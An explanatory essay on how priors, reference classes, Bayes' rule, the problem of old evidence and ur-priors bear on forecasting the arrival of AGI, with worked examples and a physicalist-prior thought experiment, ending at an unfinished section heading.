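# Priors and reference classes in forecasting advanced AI: should the existence of intelligent life count?

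## What are priors and reference classes, and why do they matter for AI forecasts?

In forecasting, a prior is the set of probabilities that someone holds before taking a stated body of evidence into account. A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to get a base rate, which is how often or how fast something happened in those cases. Forecasts of when advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will arrive depend heavily on both, because there are no earlier arrivals to count. Researchers have compared advanced AI with other ambitious research projects, the industrial revolution, open problems in mathematics and the appearance of human beings among the other animals. Choosing a different comparison, or treating different facts about the world as known at the start, can change the starting probability several-fold.

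### AGI and transformative AI

Most of these forecasts concern one of two things. The first is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. A program that drafted contracts as well as a lawyer, but at a hundred times the lawyer's fee, would not qualify. Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a 2021 forecast for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), uses this definition.

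Transformative AI means AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the industrial revolution. Karnofsky (2016) set out the idea for Open Philanthropy in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, but most readers took it to mean something smaller. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser attributes this partly to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a far more modest change. To show how large the industrial revolution's effect was, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On these measures, the change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than any around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

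AGI is defined by what it can do and transformative AI by its effects, a distinction that LessWrong's *Transformative AI* also draws. Programs well short of AGI might transform the economy, and AGI might exist for some years before much changes.

Mixing up targets can throw a forecast off by decades. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that a large 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. The median for the full automation of labor, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116. Even with the same definition, rewording the question moved answers by ten to fifteen years. Sarma and colleagues define AGI as doing most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is looser than Davidson's definition, so a date for one may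 not apply to the other.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the arithmetic for revising a prior, and it is simplest with odds. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. Evidence means the facts that a forecaster uses to revise the prior, and the revised probabilities are the posterior. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable a fact is under one hypothesis than under another. For a hypothesis *H* and a fact *D*:

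$$\frac{P(H \mid D)}{P(\text{not } H \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid H)}{P(D \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)}$$

In words, posterior odds equal the Bayes factor times the prior odds.

Orloff and Bloom (2022) work through an example in *Bayesian Updating*, their MIT course notes, about a test for a disease that affects one person in 200. The test comes back positive for 99% of people who have the disease and 2% of people who don't. For a randomly chosen person, the prior odds of having the disease are 1 to 199. A positive result has a Bayes factor of 0.99/0.02, or about 50, so the posterior odds are about 1 to 4. The person probably doesn't have the disease, even though the test is accurate. If the disease affected one person in ten, the same result would give odds of 5.5 to 1 in favor, a probability of about 85%.

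The one-in-200 figure depends on background knowledge, the facts already assumed when setting the prior, such as which population the person comes from and that the choice was random. These facts don't appear in the calculation. Suppose instead that a doctor ordered the test because the patient had a cough. The doctor could start from the rate of disease among coughing patients, or start from the general rate and multiply by a Bayes factor for the cough, but doing both would count the cough twice.

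Because the Bayes factor compares how probable a fact is under two hypotheses, a fact can fit a hypothesis and still count against it. In another of Orloff and Bloom's examples, two people left blood at a crime scene, one of type O (60% of the local population) and one of type AB (1%). A suspect, Oliver, has type O. If Oliver was there, the other person must have had type AB, which has a probability of 1%. If two strangers were there, the probability of one O and one AB is 2 × 0.6 × 0.01, or 1.2%. The Bayes factor is 0.83, so the blood is weak evidence that Oliver was absent. Likewise, the existence of intelligent life fits the idea that intelligence is easy to produce, but that alone doesn't show that it supports the idea.

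You can multiply the Bayes factors of several facts if, once you know whether the hypothesis is true, learning one fact doesn't make the others any more or less likely. Orloff and Bloom illustrate this with Marfan syndrome, a genetic disease that affects one person in 15,000. Certain eye problems have a Bayes factor of 10, and an unusually long reach around the wrist has a factor of 9. If the two signs are independent in this sense, having both multiplies a person's odds of having the disease by 90, which is still only about 6 in 1,000. Facts from the history of technology often aren't independent in this way. Computers came out of an industrial economy, so someone who has already taken the industrial revolution into account can't treat the computer as fully independent evidence.

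### The outside view

In the medical case the prior comes from counting patients. People planning projects could similarly look at how past projects turned out, but they mostly don't. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes assembling a team in the 1970s to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how long it would take to finish a draft, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the others had needed seven to ten years. Fox had known this when he made his own guess of around two years. The team finished eight years later.

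Kahneman grants that the accuracy of Fox's figures in this one case was a fluke. The general argument is that plans fail in too many ways for anyone to list, while the record of similar projects already includes the effects of divorces, illnesses and quarrels with officials. Forecasting from such a record, and not from the details of the case itself, is the outside view. (Some writers use the phrase more loosely, and EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* notes a proposal to drop it for that reason.)

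The details of the case still matter, and Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, give a procedure for combining them with the record. Suppose an editor expects a manuscript to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its kind sell 4,000 on average. The editor would correctly pick which of two manuscripts will sell better 80% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky convert that into a rough index of predictability, 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and move the forecast 60% of the way from the average to the editor's guess, to 8,800 copies. An editor with no ability to predict sales should forecast 4,000 for every book.

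Kahneman and Tversky warn against equating the base rate with the prior. A base rate is a kind of data, while a prior is defined by the order in which information comes in. The textbook team learned its base rate last, after a year of work. Using a base rate as a prior therefore requires imagining a different order of learning. Davidson explicitly imagines a person who goes into isolation when AI research begins and afterwards hears only how much money, labor and computation went into it, and that AGI has not yet arrived.

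The method is also difficult to apply to AGI because predicting its date looks like what Kahneman and Tversky considered an essentially unique problem, one with little or no useful record of similar cases. One of their examples was the date of an effective cure for leukemia. Davidson responds by giving some weight to looser analogies. This seems better than ignoring history, but it stretches the method well beyond cases like book sales, where Kahneman and Tversky thought a suitable class was fairly easy to define.

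### The reference class problem

According to Kahneman, the outside view requires the forecaster to choose the reference class properly. Theising (2024), in *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables*, traces the difficulty of this choice back to the logician John Venn, who in 1888 considered how long a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption would live. The man belongs to the class of all humans, of males, of Englishmen aged fifty or more, and of consumptives, and each class has its own life expectancy. This is an example of the reference class problem, in which one event belongs to many classes with different base rates and nothing in the event itself shows which class is the right one.

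Choosing the narrowest class doesn't solve the problem, because the more closely a class's members resemble the case, the fewer of them there are. When there are many past outcomes, a forecaster can at least test different classes. Theising did this for sales growth, using data on 21,808 American firms from 1950 to 2019 to check which characteristics picked out the most informative comparison firms, and required at least 20 members in any class. No similar test is possible for AGI, because there are no past arrivals of AGI to score a choice of class against. Davidson finds only two good past examples of a technology that transformed work and society, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. The paper *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem across many simultaneous predictions but can't solve it for an individual one.

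*The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that the problem, which philosophers usually treat as a defect of the view that probabilities are frequencies, also affects the main rival views. Bayesians face it too, the paper argues, even though a probability that is only a person's degree of belief might seem to need no reference class. The classical view divides the possibilities into equally likely cases, and the answer depends on how they are divided. The logical view makes probability a relation between a proposition and a body of evidence, but doesn't settle which evidence to use. The propensity view treats a probability as the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, and one event can be the product of many set-ups, depending on how one describes them.

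Bayesians face a dilemma over the reference class problem. Some require only that a person's degrees of belief be consistent with one another. This avoids the problem, but it makes a prior of 1% for AGI by some date and a prior of 90% equally acceptable, and Hájek objects that such a theory leaves it unclear why probabilities should guide decisions. Other Bayesians add a requirement, for example that beliefs should match known frequencies, but then they face the reference class problem again because they need to know which frequencies to match. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly concludes that calling a probability a degree of belief leaves open which objective considerations should constrain it.

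Hájek's partial remedy is to treat every probability as conditional. The probability of AGI by 2036 given that it is the goal of a research field can then differ from its probability given that it would transform society, without contradiction. This removes the puzzle of which number is the "real" one, but, as Hájek admits, forecasters still need a way to choose which conditional probability to act on.

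### Where forecasters have placed AGI

AGI has attracted an unusually varied set of comparisons. Forecasters and other researchers have treated it as:

- an ambitious goal of a scientific field
- an invention that transforms society
- a mathematical conjecture awaiting a proof
- the start of a new era of economic growth
- a new intelligent species.

Different reference classes lead to different answers because the past cases in them differ in how often they occurred, how long they took and what counts as an attempt. Davidson's classes, for instance, support probabilities of AGI by 2036 from a lower bound of 1% to an upper bound of 9%, before any adjustment for the rapid growth of AI research. Reviewers of that forecast proposed other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold.

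The spread between reference classes can be much wider. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* uses them to estimate the danger from AGI rather than its arrival date. Comparing AGI with a newly dominant species, and averaging over several measures of how often other species died out, gave a risk of about 6.7%. Comparing it with recognized threats to human survival, such as asteroids and engineered pandemics, gave about 0.005%, less than a thousandth of the first estimate.

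Critics call the resulting debates "reference-class tennis", in which each side answers the other's class with one of its own. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that using several at least shows which comparison someone must rely on to reach a high or low number. That is a fair reason to use several classes, but the right answer could still lie outside the range of results, because the range covers only the classes that somebody thought to include.

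Familiar facts also play different roles in these classes. In a class of transformative inventions, the industrial revolution is one of the successes. Comparing AGI with the goals of other research fields takes industry and laboratories for granted, since modern research fields could hardly exist without them. An argument from the appearance of an intelligent species uses human existence as a data point, although no forecaster could have observed anything else. A forecaster already knows that humans exist, that industry arose and that computers work. It is unclear whether these facts belong in the prior, in the evidence that revises it, or in the background knowledge behind both, and how much the choice changes the forecast.

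## Does it matter whether a fact is put in the prior or in the evidence?

A coherent reasoner, meaning one whose probabilities obey the rules of probability theory, reaches the same conclusion whether a fact goes into the prior or into the evidence. The reasoner only has to count each fact once and judge how probable each new fact is given those already counted. Real forecasters find this difficult because they usually know all the facts before they set a prior, so they have to work out what they would have thought without some of them.

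### Why the order makes no difference

The proof uses the chain rule: the probability that two facts are both true equals the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. For facts *A* and *B* and a hypothesis *H*, you can start with either fact:

$$P(A, B \mid H) = P(A \mid H)\,P(B \mid H, A) = P(B \mid H)\,P(A \mid H, B)$$

The same equation holds with "not *H*" in place of *H*. Dividing the first version by the second gives the Bayes factor for the two facts together:

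$$\frac{P(A, B \mid H)}{P(A, B \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(A \mid H)}{P(A \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(B \mid H, A)}{P(B \mid \text{not } H, A)}$$

Swapping *A* and *B* on the right doesn't change the left side, so the posterior odds don't change either. A forecaster can therefore multiply the prior odds by the factor for *A*, call the result a new prior, and treat only *B* as evidence. The same argument applies to a longer list of facts, taken one at a time, so the forecaster can divide the list into prior and evidence at any point.

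Here is an example with invented numbers. The prior odds that AGI is easy rather than hard to build are 1 to 9, so the probability that it is easy is 10%. Fact *A*, that early AI programs did well at tasks such as algebra, has a probability of 60% if AGI is easy and 20% if it is hard, so its Bayes factor is 3. Fact *B*, that AGI did not follow within sixty years, has a probability of 50% if AGI is easy and 90% if it is hard, so its Bayes factor is 5/9. For now, we treat the two facts as independent, given whether AGI is easy.

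| How the forecaster treats the facts | Odds that AGI is easy | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| *A* first, then *B* | 1/9 × 3 × 5/9 = 5/27 | 16% |
| *B* first, then *A* | 1/9 × 5/9 × 3 = 5/27 | 16% |
| *A* already in the prior, *B* as evidence | 1/3 × 5/9 = 5/27 | 16% |
| *A* in the prior and again as evidence | 1/3 × 3 × 5/9 = 5/9 | 36% |
| *A* in neither | 1/9 × 5/9 = 5/81 | 6% |

Both mistakes are easy to make. A forecaster might choose a prior of 25% because early programs did well, and later cite their success as a reason to go higher. Another might borrow a 10% prior from someone who set it without considering *A*, and wrongly assume that it already accounts for *A*. Each mistake puts the odds off by a factor of 3, the Bayes factor of the mishandled fact. The error is small for a weak fact but can outweigh everything else in the forecast for a very strong one.

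The calculation changes if the facts depend on each other. Suppose *B*, the absence of AGI, still has a probability of 50% if AGI is easy and the early programs did well, but 90% in every other case. If AGI is easy, the early programs had a 60% chance of doing well, so the overall probability of *B* is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 90%, or 66%. Taken alone, *B* now has a Bayes factor of 66/90, or about 0.73. Multiplying this by the 3 for *A* gives a probability of about 20%, which is too high. We have to recalculate the factor for *A* given *B*, which is about 2.3, and the answer is then 16% again.

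So the order doesn't affect the total, but it does affect how much each fact contributes. In this version, *A* contributes a factor of 3 if it comes first and 2.3 if it comes second. How much a fact matters therefore depends on what else is already known.

### The same result in a model of repeated trials

Davidson's forecast treats AI research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance *p* of producing AGI. A beta distribution, a standard way of spreading belief over the values between 0 and 1, represents the uncertainty about *p*. After *n* failed trials, the expected chance that the next one succeeds is:

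$$E(p) = \frac{1}{\gamma + n/\alpha}$$

Here γ is 1 divided by the first-trial probability, which is the chance assigned to AGI being built in the first unit of research effort. α is the number of virtual successes. The larger α is, the less each observed failure lowers the estimate from that initial probability.

The prior can be pictured as an imaginary track record. With α = 1 and γ = 10, you begin as if you had already seen one success and nine failures, so the expected chance is 1/10. Ten real failures bring the record to one success in twenty trials, and the expected chance to 1/20. Someone who starts with α = 1 and γ = 20, as if after one success and nineteen failures, also has an expected chance of 1/20 before seeing any real trials. Davidson calls the two "pragmatically indistinguishable" because their whole distributions over *p* are identical, not just their averages. Ten more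 failures would take both of them to 1/30.

Agreeing on the average alone wouldn't be enough. A third person who starts with γ = 20 and α = 0.5 also has an expected chance of 1/20, but ten failures would lower it to 1/40. Moving a fact into the prior therefore means carrying over the whole distribution, not just its average, because the distribution determines how much new evidence changes the expected chance.

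In general, observing *n* failures has the same effect as adding *n*/α to γ. Davidson applies this to attempts to automate thought before 1956, when AI research began as a field. A forecaster who considers those attempts informative can either count them as failures or start in 1956 with a lower first-trial probability. If they amount to 100 trials and α = 1, starting from γ = 200 and counting the 100 failures gives an expected chance of 1/300 in 1956, the same as starting in 1956 with γ = 300. A forecaster who starts with γ = 300 because of the earlier failures and then counts them as well makes the double-counting mistake again and gets 1/400.

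The word "prior" is relative in the same way. Davidson calls the model's result a prior but notes that it is technically also a posterior, because it already reflects the failure to build AGI by the end of 2020. It also reflects that a scientific field set out to build AGI, that such fields have produced many major technologies, and that most relevant experts think AGI is feasible. It leaves out what AI systems have achieved and when AI researchers expect AGI, so that readers can add these later. A reader who lowered the result because "people have been trying since 1956 and haven't managed it" would be counting that failure twice.

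### The problem of old evidence

In these examples the reasoner starts with a probability and then learns the facts one by one. But someone forecasting AGI today learned about the industrial revolution at school, and may have done so before forming any view about AGI. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour argued, in a chapter called "Why I Am Not a Bayesian", that the standard Bayesian account fails in cases like this.

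On that account, evidence confirms a hypothesis *H* if *H* is more probable given the evidence than it was without it (Barnes 2009, *Postlude on old evidence*). Learning a fact means raising its probability to 1, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* treats as the first stage of updating, with the changes to other beliefs following from it. Once a fact *E* has a probability of 1, it is certain whether or not *H* is true, so the Bayes factor is 1 and *P*(*H* | *E*) equals *P*(*H*). It seems to follow that a fact you already know can't confirm anything.

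This conflicts with how scientists reason. Mercury's orbit slowly rotates around the sun, and astronomers knew the rate before Albert Einstein proposed general relativity. Einstein still considered the theory's ability to explain the rotation strong evidence for it.

Opinions differ on how serious the problem is. The blog post *the problem of old evidence* discusses a book by the philosophers Jan Sprenger and Stephan Hartmann, who count the problem among the "most troubling and persistent challenges" for the Bayesian theory of confirmation. The astronomer William Jefferys argues in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data* that Glymour made an elementary error.

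Part of the disagreement comes from treating two puzzles as one. Meacham separates them in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*. The first is how people should change their minds when they notice that a theory explains a fact they already knew. The second is what it means for a fact to support a theory after they have already taken the fact into account. The first puzzle is mostly about human limitations, since a person may have missed the connection earlier or never heard of the theory. As Monton (2006) points out in *God, Fine-Tuning, and the Problem of Old Evidence*, an ideal reasoner would have had every hypothesis in mind from the beginning and would have adjusted correctly when each fact arrived. The second puzzle matters more for forecasting, because a forecaster who wants to know whether a probability already reflects the industrial revolution needs to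 know what the probability would have been if that fact had been left out.

#### Asking how probable the fact would have been

The simplest reply to Glymour's problem is that a likelihood measures how probable a fact *would be* if the hypothesis were true, not how sure anyone is of the fact now. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) argues for this subjunctive reading of the conditional probabilities in Bayes' rule, under which Glymour's problem was never a real one.

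A coin example shows the appeal of counting a fact as evidence even when we already know it. Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, considers a coin that has landed heads three times. Before the tosses, the coin was equally likely to be fair or two-headed. A fair coin lands heads three times in a row with probability 1/8, and a two-headed coin always does, so the three heads should lower the probability that the coin is fair from 1/2 to 1/9. It would be plainly wrong to leave it at 1/2 on the grounds that the three heads have already happened and so have a probability of 1 either way.

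The reply works well for the coin because each hypothesis about it fixes the probability of three heads. A hypothesis about how hard AGI is doesn't similarly fix the probability of an industrial revolution, so the forecaster still has to decide what to hold constant when imagining that the revolution might not have happened. *Novel Predictive Success* also warns of overfitting, in which people shape a theory around facts they already know and then overestimate how strongly it predicted them. A theory of technological progress written today will probably fit the history of computing, partly because its author knew that history.

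#### Imagining or remembering not knowing

Other philosophers have proposed alternatives to using your current probabilities. One, which Meacham attributes to Daniel Garber and Colin Howson, is the counterfactual prior, which consists of the probabilities you would have if you didn't know the fact. The problem is that these probabilities depend on why you don't know it. If you didn't know about the industrial revolution, that might be because it never happened or because you had never read any history, and your other beliefs would be very different in the two cases.

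Even when the counterfactual is clear, it can give the wrong answer. In an example from Patrick Maher that Meacham repeats, an author knows that her work is popular and takes this as a sign that it is important. If she hadn't known this, she wouldn't have regarded popularity as a sign of importance. Her counterfactual probabilities therefore imply that popularity is not evidence of importance for her, although it is evidence given what she actually believes.

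A second proposal is to use the probabilities you actually had before you learned the fact. Whether a fact supports a hypothesis then depends on what you happened to learn first. Suppose the hypothesis is that at least one of two coins landed heads. If you learn that the first coin landed heads, you become certain of the hypothesis, so learning that the second did too can't make you more certain. The proposal therefore implies that only the first heads supports the hypothesis, and that only the second would have if you had looked at that coin first. Meacham objects that both should count, whatever the order.

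In 2000, Ellery Eells and Branden Fitelson proposed a repair in which you start from the probabilities you had before you learned anything relevant, add whatever background knowledge the question takes for granted, and then see what difference the fact makes. In the coin example, this lets you ask about each coin without assuming the result of the other. It is also sensible practice for forecasters, because they have to list the background knowledge before estimating a Bayes factor.

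The repair still works only if there was a time before you learned anything relevant. Meacham raises the possibility of someone who has had a piece of evidence from the beginning, such as a robot first switched on with a fact already in its memory. The robot has no earlier probabilities to go back to.

#### Ur-priors

The robot's case leads to the ur-prior, a set of probabilities that comes before all evidence and encodes how a person should respond to any body of evidence. It need not match what anyone has ever believed. A person's current probabilities should equal the ur-prior conditional on everything the person now knows. With an ur-prior, you can add the background knowledge, then add the fact, and compare the results, even if you have always known the fact.

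It is less clear what an ur-prior is. If it is the person's first probabilities, the robot's problem returns, because the robot's first probabilities already include the stored fact. Another option is to count any function as an ur-prior if combining it with the person's evidence at each time gives the probabilities they actually had at that time. Meacham shows that if the person has always known some fact, infinitely many functions pass this test.

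In the AGI example, suppose a forecaster has always known that early AI programs did well, and now gives odds of 1 to 3 that AGI is easy. The forecaster's ur-prior odds might have been 1 to 9, with a Bayes factor of 3 for the early successes, or 1 to 30 with a factor of 10, or 1 to 3 with a factor of 1. All of these give the same forecast today and, with suitable likelihoods for later facts, will give the same forecast after any new evidence. The same is true of the γ = 10 and γ = 20 observers. A coherent reasoner can move facts between prior and evidence without changing the forecast, so we can't tell from the forecast which facts were in the prior.

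Meacham prefers to base the ur-prior on a person's evidential standards, roughly what the person finds plausible apart from any evidence, and to require that these standards also satisfy other norms of rationality. This can give a definite answer about the early AI programs. But people's standards may change, and the proposal doesn't include a rule for how they should. Two reasonable people could also have different standards and so assign different Bayes factors to the same familiar fact. Ur-priors let them state this disagreement precisely but don't settle it.

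### One's own existence

Your own existence is the hardest case of old evidence. You could try to remember what you believed before you heard of the industrial revolution, or ask someone who hasn't heard of it. But you had no beliefs before you existed, so there are no earlier probabilities to recover. Asking what probabilities you would have if you didn't exist doesn't help either, because you wouldn't have any.

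A tempting conclusion is that existence can't be evidence for anything, since its probability is always 1 for whoever is doing the reasoning. Monton rejects this with a thought experiment. God tells you that a closed box contains either a black ball or a white one, and you give each a probability of 50%. God then explains that a random number from 1 to 20 determined both the color of the ball and whether the universe would permit life:

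| Random number | Universe | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | no life possible | black |
| 10 | no life possible | white |
| 11–19 | life possible | white |
| 20 | life possible | black |

Since you are alive, the number was between 11 and 20. Nine of those ten numbers go with a white ball, so you should raise your probability of white from 50% to 90%. The explanation alone wouldn't justify this, because ten of the twenty numbers go with each color. You also need the fact that the universe permits life, which you were certain of all along.

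The example shows that existence can count as evidence in some cases. But God supplies all the probabilities in it, and outside the thought experiment someone has to choose them. The result can depend heavily on the starting point. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that life on Earth isn't evidence about whether life starts easily on planets like ours, because we were bound to find ourselves on a planet where it had started. He gave this fact a probability of 1 whether or not life starts easily, which makes the Bayes factor 1. Whitmire treats life as old evidence and judges its probability from a point before life began, as about 1 if life starts easily and less than 1/10 if it doesn't. The Bayes factor is then more than 10, which would raise the probability that life starts easily from 50% to above 90%. But nobody existed to hold the prior Whitmire describes, and being able to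 imagine it doesn't show that observers should reason from it.

Monton uses an ur-prior for existence, as the best approach available, but describes two difficulties with it. Both arise in the fine-tuning argument for God, according to which constants of physics such as the strength of gravity fall within the narrow range that permits life, and this is evidence that God chose them.

The first difficulty is that the existence of life is tied to many other beliefs. Many Christians believe in God partly because of what the Bible reports about Jesus, but if Jesus lived, the universe permits life. An ur-prior that leaves out the existence of life must therefore also leave out Jesus, the human eye and consciousness. For most believers, this makes the ur-prior probability of God much lower than their current one. Adding the fact that the universe permits life raises the probability again, but perhaps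 only to where it was before. Similarly, a forecaster who thinks AGI is feasible because human brains can think must remove that confidence from the prior before counting human existence as evidence.

The second difficulty is deciding which background knowledge to keep. If you imagine knowing the laws of physics but not the values of the constants, learning how narrow the life-permitting range is would strengthen the case for God. If you instead imagine knowing what kinds of particles exist but not the laws they follow, facts about the constants in our particular laws would make no difference, because you would be considering every possible set of laws. Monton finds nothing in the literature on old evidence, or in the requirements of rationality, that favors one starting point over the other. The facts don't settle this choice, just as they don't settle the choice of reference class.

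Physicists and philosophers also disagree about which role the fact should play. Friederich (2019), in *A New Fine-Tuning Argument for the Multiverse*, observes that in the usual fine-tuning argument for many universes, the life-friendliness of our universe is the evidence, while in typical reasoning about observers it is background knowledge. Anyone who uses human existence to judge how hard intelligence is to produce faces the same choice. They must also decide whether the imagined starting point is the laws of physics alone, a habitable planet, or a planet where life has already begun.

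## What would someone who knew only physics expect, and what does the existence of human minds add?

The most remote of these starting points is that of someone who knows the laws of physics and believes that any mind must be a physical system, but hasn't learned that life exists anywhere. We can call this person's probabilities a physicalist prior, although that isn't an established term. Nobody has ever been in this position, but imagining it lets us add familiar facts one at a time and see which beliefs about AGI each one changes.

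The imagined reasoner must have limited powers of calculation. With unlimited powers, someone who knew the laws of physics could work out how every possible arrangement of atoms would behave. Some of those arrangements are human brains, so this person would know that matter can think even if they had never heard of humans. Real physicists can't do this calculation, so learning that brains exist partly takes its place.

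### A prior for intelligent life

*The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (Lacki 2016) attempts to work out something close to a physicalist prior. It considers the probability *P* that a suitable site, such as a rocky planet, produces a species able to build technology that can signal between stars. The observable universe contains about 5 × 10²⁰ rocky planets besides Earth, so we are probably alone in it if *P* is well below 1 in 5 × 10²⁰, and probably not alone if *P* is well above that.

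Nobody knows *P* even roughly. People often express this kind of ignorance with a log prior, which gives the same weight to every factor of ten. The physicist Max Tegmark used one to argue that we are probably alone, since only about 21 factors of ten lie above the threshold and any number could lie below it. But the result depends on the smallest value of *P* that the prior allows. If that limit comes from the number of possible states of the observable universe, *P* could be as small as one in a number with about 10¹²² digits. The log prior then gives a probability of roughly 1 in 10¹²² that anyone else exists. No discovery could change the mind of someone who held this prior, because fraud or hallucination would always be a more likely explanation.

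Lacki's alternative starts from the number of conditions that intelligence requires. Suppose there are *N* independent conditions, each with a probability of 1/2, so that *P* = 2^(−*N*). Ten conditions make *P* about 1 in 1,000, and a hundred make it about 1 in 10³⁰. Optimists think that a few conditions matter and pessimists think that thousands do, so Lacki gives equal weight to each tenfold range of *N*. The range from 10 to 100 conditions gets as much weight as the range from 1,000 to 10,000. Since *N* is proportional to the logarithm of 1/*P*, the prior is flat in the logarithm of a logarithm, hence "log log". To avoid infinities when *P* is close to 1, Lacki spreads the weight evenly over

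$$\Pi = \ln(1 - \ln P)$$

This quantity is 0 when *P* is 1, and its maximum depends on the smallest value of *P* allowed. Lacki finds that value by counting states. If a system has *e*^*S* equally likely states and only one of them leads to intelligence, *P* is *e*^(−*S*). Lacki's best estimate uses the number of possible DNA sequences as long as the human genome, which has 3 billion positions and four possible letters at each. *S* is then 3 × 10⁹ × ln 4, or about 4 × 10⁹, and Π runs from 0 to 22.1. *P* is above the threshold of 1 in 5 × 10²⁰ when Π is below 3.9. The probability that other intelligent species exist in the observable universe is therefore about 3.9/22.1, or 18%.

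The other 82% of the weight goes to smaller values of *P*. The same formula gives a 65% chance that *P* is below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ and a 34% chance that it is below 1 in a number with a million digits.

Despite this, the log log prior responds to evidence. Lacki imagines a survey of ten billion planets that reports intelligent life on one of them, with a 1 in 10 billion chance that the report is a mistake. If both priors allow *P* to be as small as one in a number with 10¹⁰⁰ digits, someone using the log prior would still put the probability that *P* is as high as the report implies at only about 1 in 10⁹⁰, while someone using the log log prior would accept the report. Even if the chance of a mistake were 1 in 100,000, Lacki's approximation for the log log prior gives about 95% confidence in the report.

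The result depends on how much biology goes into the count of states:

| States counted | Probability of other intelligent species |
|---|---|
| The whole observable universe | 1.4% |
| A planet's biosphere | 3.5% |
| One human-sized organism | 5.8% |
| A first cell | 14% |
| The human genome | 18% |
| The proteins that the genome encodes | 22% |
| The basic shapes of those proteins | 33% |

Only the first row requires no knowledge of biology. The 18% estimate depends on knowing about DNA and the length of the human genome, and on assuming that life isn't extraordinarily rare. Most of the difference between 1.4% and 18% therefore comes from background knowledge that someone who knew only physics wouldn't have.

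The 1.4% figure rests on Lacki's assumption that at least one state leads to intelligence, so the prior gives no weight to the idea that matter can't think. But it doesn't use our existence as evidence about how large *P* is, because Lacki treats the universe as essentially infinite, where beings like us would appear somewhere however small *P* was. In a finite universe, our existence would count against combinations of a tiny *P* and few planets. Whether that mainly raised our estimate of *P* or of the universe's size would depend on how we had weighted the combinations beforehand, which Lacki calls a "somewhat arbitrary" decision.

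A small *P* wouldn't necessarily mean that AGI is hard to build. If a hundred conditions with even odds must all hold at once by luck, success takes about 10³⁰ attempts. An engineer who can test each condition separately needs about two attempts for each, or 200 in total. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1976) argues more generally that the effort of designing something all at once grows exponentially with the number of parts, while designing it in stages takes effort proportional to the number of stages. Engineers have this advantage only if they can recognize partial success. If nothing works until all hundred conditions hold, they also need about 10³⁰ attempts.

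### Possibility, buildability and date

People who cite the human brain as a reason to expect AGI may have any of three claims in mind:

- **Possibility:** matter can realize intelligence.
- **Buildability:** machines that people can build can realize it.
- **Date:** engineers will build such a machine within a given amount of effort, or by a given year.

Each claim requires the one before it, so the chain rule gives

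$$P(\text{AGI by a date}) = P(\text{possible}) \times P(\text{buildable} \mid \text{possible}) \times P(\text{by the date} \mid \text{buildable})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the physicalist reasoner starts with 50% for the first term, 40% for the second and 10% for the third, which gives a forecast of 2%. Certainty that intelligence is possible doubles the forecast to 4%, and certainty that it is also buildable raises it to 10%. Raising it further requires evidence about how quickly engineers will succeed. If the first term had started at 95%, certainty that intelligence is possible would have raised the forecast by only about a twentieth.

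The reasoner now learns four facts in order:

| Fact | Possibility | Buildability | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life exists | Some support | Little | Almost none |
| Human intelligence exists | Nearly settled | Strong support, if machines can reproduce what the brain does | Little without further premises |
| Industry arose | Nothing new | Some support | Some support |
| Digital computers work | Nothing new | Strong support, if what the brain does is computable | Some support, given an estimate of the computing power and software needed |

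The existence of life shows that matter can form complex systems that reproduce and evolve. It is weak evidence about intelligence because, as Lacki notes, the great majority of living things are single-celled organisms, which survive without intelligence.

If minds are physical and matter couldn't realize intelligence, human minds would not exist. Their existence therefore has zero probability if intelligence is impossible, and the Bayes factor in favor of possibility is infinite. This holds even though only intelligent beings could make the observation, because there would be no such beings if intelligence were impossible. The evidence nearly settles the question, but the argument assumes that minds are physical, which may be wrong. Masley, in *Ideas from philosophy I use to think about AI*, reports that 52% of professional philosophers accept or lean toward physicalism, as do 60% of those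 who specialize in the philosophy of mind.

The reasoner also learns from the rise of industry that an intelligent species can organize itself to design complicated machines, some of which outperform animals. Moravec argues that civilization develops new capabilities orders of magnitude faster than biological evolution does, because people can share ideas and predict the results of simple experiments. This is evidence about when AGI might arrive, but the reasoner still doesn't know how many such advances it would take.

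A reasoner who also knows about digital computers knows that a single machine can run any program, given enough time and memory. If a program can reproduce the processes behind the brain's abilities, a computer could in principle have those abilities too. But someone would still have to find the right program, and the time and memory it needs could cost far more than anyone can afford. AGI as defined here must cost no more than the human it replaces.

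### From brains to machines

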